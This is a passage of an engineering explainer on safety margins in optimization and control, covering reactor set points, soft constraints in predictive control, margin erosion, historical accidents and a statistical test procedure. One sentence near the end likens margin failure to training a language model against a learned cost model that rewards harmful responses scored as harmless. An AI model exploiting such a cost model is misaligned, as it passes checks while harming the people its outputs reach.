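| Interval margin | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The margins made the calculated sidelobe level 3.6 and 6 times worse than the nominal design's 0.018. But nobody can build an antenna that achieves 0.018, so the fair comparison is with the nominal design's level once built, which is 97 or more. With errors of 0.1%, that design also missed the required response by up to 1,338.

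The nominal design is fragile because it relies on large contributions cancelling each other. An error of 0.1% in each weight can produce a response of 536 only if the absolute values of the 40 rings' contributions add up to about 536,000. With exact weights, the contributions cancel to 0.018 or less, as the large terms did in constraint 372. If the engineer kept the nominal weights, no useful margin could cover such errors. The optimizer found other weights that give a slightly worse pattern with far less cancellation.

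Ben-Tal and Nemirovski got a similar result when they minimized the root-mean-square distance from an ideal pattern instead. The nominal design had a distance of 0.014 without errors, but between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of 0.1%. The protected design stayed at about 0.025, even with errors of 2%.

Protecting the truss, a frame of thin bars, against unintended loads barely reduced its stiffness under the intended one. The designer had to distribute a fixed amount of material so that the frame deforms as little as possible under a given load. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measured this by the compliance, which is lower for a stiffer frame, and set the nominal design's compliance to 1. A different load with only 1% of the intended force raised that design's compliance to 17.

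They then kept the 12 joints that the nominal design used and optimized the frame for the intended load together with any stray load up to 10% as large. The compliance under the intended load rose by 0.24%, to 1.0024, while the worst compliance over all these loads fell from more than 3,360 to 1.003. The nominal design presumably had almost no stiffness in directions where the intended load applied no force, and a little well-placed material was enough to provide it.

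A safety margin worsens the objective substantially when the optimizer can't move to a solution that needs a smaller margin. The reactor's output depends on high temperature, so every kelvin of margin loses product, and no other set point avoids the loss. Stricter conformal margins caused similarly large losses on the simulated methane reactor. An engineer can check whether a solution with a smaller margin exists by re-solving the problem with a margin that depends on the decision. If the new solution needs a much smaller margin than the old one would have, protection will probably worsen the objective only slightly, as it did for most NETLIB problems.

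### A wider margin or a smaller error

A margin of kσ costs about λkσ, so reducing the error's standard deviation by Δσ is worth about

λ·k·Δσ.

Suppose a better model or controller would cut the reactor's σ from 2 to 1.5 K. At a violation rate of 1%, the margin shrinks by 1.2 K and output rises by 2.3 kg a batch. Over 500 batches a year, that adds about 1,160 kg of product, and the engineer can compare its value with the price of the better model or controller. This slightly underestimates the benefit if damage grows with the size of the violation, because the remaining violations also become smaller.

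The engineer could instead keep the margin at 4.7 K and use the lower σ to reduce the violation rate from 1% to about 0.1%. With σ still at 2 K, widening the margin enough to reach the same rate would lose 3 kg a batch.

Better feedback can be worth much more. In the evaporator described earlier, it shrank the back-off by 4.49 percentage points of concentration. At $229 an hour per point, the estimated gain in profit is $1,028 an hour, and the actual gain was $1,050. The estimate is slightly low, as expected if the cost per point rises with the size of the margin.

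The largest source of error is the best one to work on first. The variances of independent errors add, so a σ of 2 K might come from 1.8 K due to variable feed and 0.87 K due to the thermometer. A perfect thermometer would reduce σ by only 0.2 K, worth 0.9 kg a batch. Halving the variation from the feed would reduce it by 0.75 K, worth 3.5 kg a batch.

More data can also shrink the margin without changing the plant. In the earlier example, going from 10 to 100 measured residuals lowered k from 2.91 to 1.93. With σ at about 2 K, the 90 extra measurements gain 3.9 kg a batch.

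Correcting a known constant bias in the model, by contrast, does not increase output. If the hottest spot is always 3 K hotter than the model predicts, the engineer can add 3 K to either the margin or the model's prediction, and the optimizer returns the same set point.

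## How margins fail and how to test one

A margin large enough for the measured error can still fail to prevent violations. It may leave the optimizer no usable decisions, send it to a different limit, protect the wrong quantity, or shrink over the years.

### When no decision satisfies the tightened limits

Suppose the reactor also has a minimum temperature of 412 K, below which the reaction stalls, and the engineer puts a 5 K margin on both limits. The set point must then be at least 417 K and at most 415 K, which is impossible. Margins of 3.5 K would leave a range of 1 K, just enough for a controller that holds the set point to within 0.5 K.

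Such a conflict is hard to see in a large problem. The engineer can check for one by multiplying all the margins by a common factor t and using the optimizer to find the largest t for which some decision still satisfies every tightened constraint. If that value is below 1, the planned margins cannot all hold. For the reactor it is 0.8. The remedies are again to use a more accurate model, change the plant or accept partial protection.

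A controller can also run out of permitted plans during operation. A tube-based controller always has a next plan while every disturbance stays within the bound, so an infeasible problem is a sign that the bound or the model is wrong. But the controller still has to send a command. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, mention one remedy, which is to drop the limits for part of the horizon until a plan exists. They warn that this may cause large violations and gives the engineer no way to adjust their size. The popular alternative is a soft constraint,

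ĝ(x) + m ≤ s, with s ≥ 0 and a penalty on s.

Control engineers call s a slack variable, although it measures how far the plan exceeds the tightened limit. "Overrun" is a clearer name.

### How soft constraints give the margin back

An overrun uses up the margin before it violates the model constraint. In the reactor with a 5 K margin, a 5 K overrun puts the set point back at 420 K. The solver returns a normal solution, and the log contains no set point above 420 K.

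Whether this happens depends on the penalty. A proportional penalty prevents any avoidable overrun if its price per unit of overrun exceeds the multiplier, a result that *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) credits to Kerrigan and Maciejowski. If the product sells for €1 per kilogram, the multiplier is €2 per kelvin, and a penalty of €3 per kelvin keeps the set point at 415 K. If the product's price doubles, each kelvin of overrun earns €4 and costs €3, so the optimizer raises the set point past 415 K, and then past 420 K, until something else stops it. According to *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018), engineers are unlikely to know the multipliers in advance, which is a reason to choose large penalties.

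A quadratic penalty, like the earlier one on set points above 420 K, always leaves some overrun. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) shows in a lemma that when the penalty and a quadratic loss have equal weights, the optimizer stops halfway between the limit and the point it would choose without a limit. If the reactor's output peaked at 425 K, a tightened limit of 415 K would lead to a set point of 420 K, using up the whole 5 K margin.

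Some soft constraints are mistakes. *OptArgus* (2026), which deals with errors language models make when writing optimization models, lists replacing a hard limit with a penalty among the most dangerous. In its example, the stock in an intermediate tank must never fall below a safety level. If the code only penalizes a shortfall and the penalty is too small, the optimizer may let the stock drop below that level to save production costs.

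A high penalty does not replace a margin, because it acts on the predicted state. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) notes that soft constraints on predictions without disturbances do not guarantee that the disturbed plant stays within its limits. The simulated reactor in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* had soft constraints at its backed-off limits. Tripling the penalty did not change the share of runs without violations, but it raised the solver's near-worst iteration count from 246 to 740. The back-offs, by contrast, reduced the violation score of the fifth-worst run from 6.7 to 0.0045. The remaining violations therefore probably came from disturbances and model error rather than too low a penalty.

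*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) compared a soft-constrained controller with a robust one on a simulated rocket landing. The soft-constrained controller broke safety limits and oscillated, while the robust one did neither. But the soft-constrained controller also had no margin, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from softening the constraints.

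### Three controllers for a balancing robot

A margin normally reduces the number of states from which a controller can operate. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated self-balancing two-wheeled robot in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They compared a simple feedback rule with a cap on motor voltage, ordinary MPC, and MPC with limits tightened for input disturbances of up to 0.075 V. All three controllers recovered from the same 58.48% of 5,000 random starting states.

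These results do not show that the margin had no drawback, because both predictive controllers had soft limits, set at 0.5 m/s for the robot's speed and 0.75 rad for its tilt. The starting states ranged up to 1 m/s and 1.5 rad. If they were spread evenly, only a quarter of them satisfied both limits, so more than half of the successful recoveries began outside the limits. With hard limits, neither controller would have had a permitted plan from those states.

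The test also counted a recovery as a success even if the robot broke its speed and tilt limits. Fici and colleagues set out to compare the sets of states from which the three controllers can recover, and they conclude that these sets are probably very similar. They did not test whether softening the limits explains the similarity. An engineer who wants to know how much a margin restricts recovery should run the comparison with hard limits or count how often the robot exceeds the soft ones.

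### Keeping soft constraints from using up the margin

A positive overrun s is the sign of a lost margin, so the controller should record s at every step and raise an alarm when it stays above zero for long. The engineer should also recompute the multipliers when prices change and keep the penalty above them.

Zeilinger and colleagues combine a robust margin with soft constraints. The margin covers disturbances up to a stated size, and the soft constraints apply only when a larger one occurs. Their controller keeps hard limits on inputs. It also restricts how far the end of the plan may leave the usual terminal set, because relaxing that requirement completely would lose the guarantee of stability.

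An overrun may also persist. If the controller shifts its old plan forward by one step, the total overrun can stay the same. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) tightens the soft limits a little more at each predicted step, which guarantees that the total overrun decreases toward zero in the model.

With several soft limits, the penalty weights also determine which limit is relaxed. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) simulated a sudden 1 m change in a pedestrian's detected position. With one set of weights, the controller mainly relaxed the acceleration limit, and with another it relaxed a different limit. Tuning the weights gets harder as the number of soft limits grows, so the paper's method fixes the order of relaxation in advance.

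### When the margin moves the optimizer somewhere worse

Suppose the reactor must now make a fixed amount of product per batch, as quickly as possible. A batch takes 10 hours at 420 K, and each kelvin below that adds 0.4 hours. A by-product gas raises the pressure by 0.5 bar per hour, and the pressure limit is 6 bar. The model can underestimate the pressure by up to 0.8 bar.

| | No temperature margin | 5 K temperature margin |
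|---|---|---|
| Set point | 420 K | 415 K |
| Batch time | 10 h | 12 h |
| Predicted pressure | 5.0 bar | 6.0 bar |
| Worst pressure | 5.8 bar | 6.8 bar |

Without the temperature margin, the perturbation test would correctly show that the pressure limit needs no margin. The temperature margin lengthens the batch and makes the pressure limit active. A pressure margin of 0.8 bar does not solve the problem, because it limits batches to 10.4 hours, and a batch at 415 K needs 12 hours. The engineer has to improve the pressure model, vent the gas or make smaller batches.

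A margin can also send the optimizer to a region where the model is less accurate. Suppose the original reactor has a second, untested recipe that yields 8 kg less than the first does at 420 K. The model predicts a hottest spot of 414 K for the second recipe, but the actual temperature would be 423 K. A 5 K margin would reduce the first recipe's yield by 10 kg, so the optimizer switches to the second and violates the limit. The first recipe would have stayed within the limit with the same margin, since its hottest spot would have been 418 K when the model predicted 415 K.

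The engineer can detect both problems by increasing the margin in small steps and recording the returned decision and the active constraints at each step. If the decision jumps or a new constraint becomes active, earlier error measurements no longer apply. The engineer should then measure the error at the new decision or keep the optimizer within the range already measured.

It is unclear how often a margin makes matters worse in practice. In the six runs where Thind and colleagues found more violations with a conformal margin than without one, the increase was at most three in 200, which could easily be chance.

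### When the margin is on the wrong quantity

A temperature margin protects against errors in temperature. In a reactor that receives feed gradually, a lower temperature can let unreacted material build up and later react all at once. If the model leaves out this buildup, lowering the set point by another 5 K increases the recorded temperature slack but makes the hazard worse.

In 2007 a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded and killed four people after its cooling apparently failed. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not recognized the danger of a runaway reaction. The board's tests also revealed a second, more energetic reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, which occurred at a higher temperature than the intended one. A margin sized from a model of the intended reaction alone could not have allowed for the heat of the second.

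A margin can also fail because the system misclassifies the object it should apply to. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A larger safety distance around pedestrians would not have helped if the software never applied it to her.

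The typical sign of a missing constraint is an incident or near miss while every modelled limit still has slack. To find missing constraints earlier, the engineer can ask people who did not build the model to list ways the plant could cause harm, then check that each has a constraint or a separate safeguard. When a category is uncertain, the system can apply the strictest plausible limit.

### When the margin wears away

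Suppose scale builds up in the reactor's cooling jacket and raises the hottest spot by 0.1 K a month. At a set point of 415 K, the residual starts at 3 K and the true slack at 2 K. The slack is gone after 20 months, although nobody has changed the margin, the model or the optimizer. The repair is to clean the jacket or update the model, and to schedule another measurement of the residual.

People can also use up a margin deliberately. If a plant runs for years without a violation, the margin looks like wasted output, and the operators may raise the set point by a kelvin. Another year without a violation then seems to justify raising it by another kelvin. The online conformal rule similarly lowers the margin after each success until there is a miss.

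Something similar happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings sealing the booster rockets' joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, in an appendix to the official accident report, objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. The erosion was evidence that something was wrong, and the officials had no basis to treat the remaining two thirds as a margin.

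Reducing a margin should require the same evidence as setting it. A hundred batches without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of almost 3%, so they don't justify a lower margin when the target is 1%. Measuring how much slack those batches had would be more informative.

### Does a margin only move the edge?

A margin protects the reactor even if the optimizer runs every batch exactly at the tightened limit, as it did with the original one. The reactor still overheats only when its hottest spot passes 420 K, so the distance between the two limits protects it.

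The reply holds only if the true limit stays where it was and the optimizer gains nothing by making the model wrong. The first condition fails if the limit drifts, or if a colleague learns of the 5 K margin and installs a weaker cooling pump because there seems to be room.

The second condition fails if some change in the decision raises both performance and the residual without changing the model constraint. Suppose the optimizer can also aim a jet of coolant, and the model relies on a thermometer near the jet. For each kelvin the jet cools the thermometer, the optimizer can make the rest of the tank 1 K hotter, which adds 2 kg of product. A 5 K margin does not reduce this gain. If the jet can cool the thermometer by 12 K, the optimizer will use all 12, and the hottest spot will reach 427 K while the thermometer reads 415 K.

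Thind and colleagues' example with the omitted variable u has the same structure. The range of u is 1, and any smaller margin leaves the decisions at u = 1 unsafe, while a margin of 1 permits only v = 0. Training a language model against a learned cost model can fail in a similar way if harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless earn a higher reward.

A larger margin is a poor fix here. It is better to restrict the variable that increases the error, or to use a measurement that the optimizer's decisions cannot distort, such as a reading from a second thermometer away from the jet.

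### A test procedure

A good test uses the whole system as it will run, including the optimizer:

1. **Fix the design.** The engineer settles the model, margin, penalties, solver and number of starting points before the test begins.
2. **Draw new problems.** They should vary in the same way as real use, with different prices, feeds and disturbances.
3. **Check the returned decisions.** The check uses the real system, if a violation there would be harmless, or an independent simulator. For the reactor, that means a simulator that does not assume perfect mixing.
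4. **Record more than pass or fail.** The engineer notes the true slack, the model slack, the active constraints and any overrun. A problem without a solution counts as a failure.
5. **Change the optimizer and repeat.** A different solver, more starting points or a longer search may find errors that the first one missed. If violations increase with search effort, the margin is unlikely to remain adequate after the next upgrade.

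If the margin fails, the engineer has to test the revised one on fresh problems.

#### How many trials are enough

If n independent trials produce no violations, the violation rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

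Even if 300 trials produce zero violations, a process that runs 500 batches a year could still have up to five violations a year. One violation in the 300 trials raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

The test is likely to succeed only if the true violation rate is well below the target. A margin with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

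The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 batches use feed from only ten deliveries, and the model's error depends almost entirely on the delivery. The test then contains about ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

#### Tracking the true slack

Counting violations ignores how close the other trials came. Two margins may both have no violations in 300 trials, although the smallest true slack was 1.5 K with one and 0.02 K with the other. The engineer should look at the whole distribution, especially its lowest few percent, and keep measuring it after the system goes into use. At any decision,

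residual = model slack − true slack,

so the same measurements show whether the model is getting worse.

In the reactor with the scaled jacket, suppose the true slack varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.5 K. After five months, the average slack has fallen from 2 to 1.5 K, but only about one batch in 700 violates the limit, so a count of violations would probably still be zero. An average over 25 batches has a standard error of 0.1 K, so the 0.5 K decline is already clear. After ten months, the average is 1 K and about 2% of batches violate the limit.

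Before operation starts, the engineer should choose the alarm level, such as an average slack of 1.5 K, and decide what to do when the slack reaches it. In this plant, the operators could lower the set point until someone has cleaned the jacket and measured the residual again.
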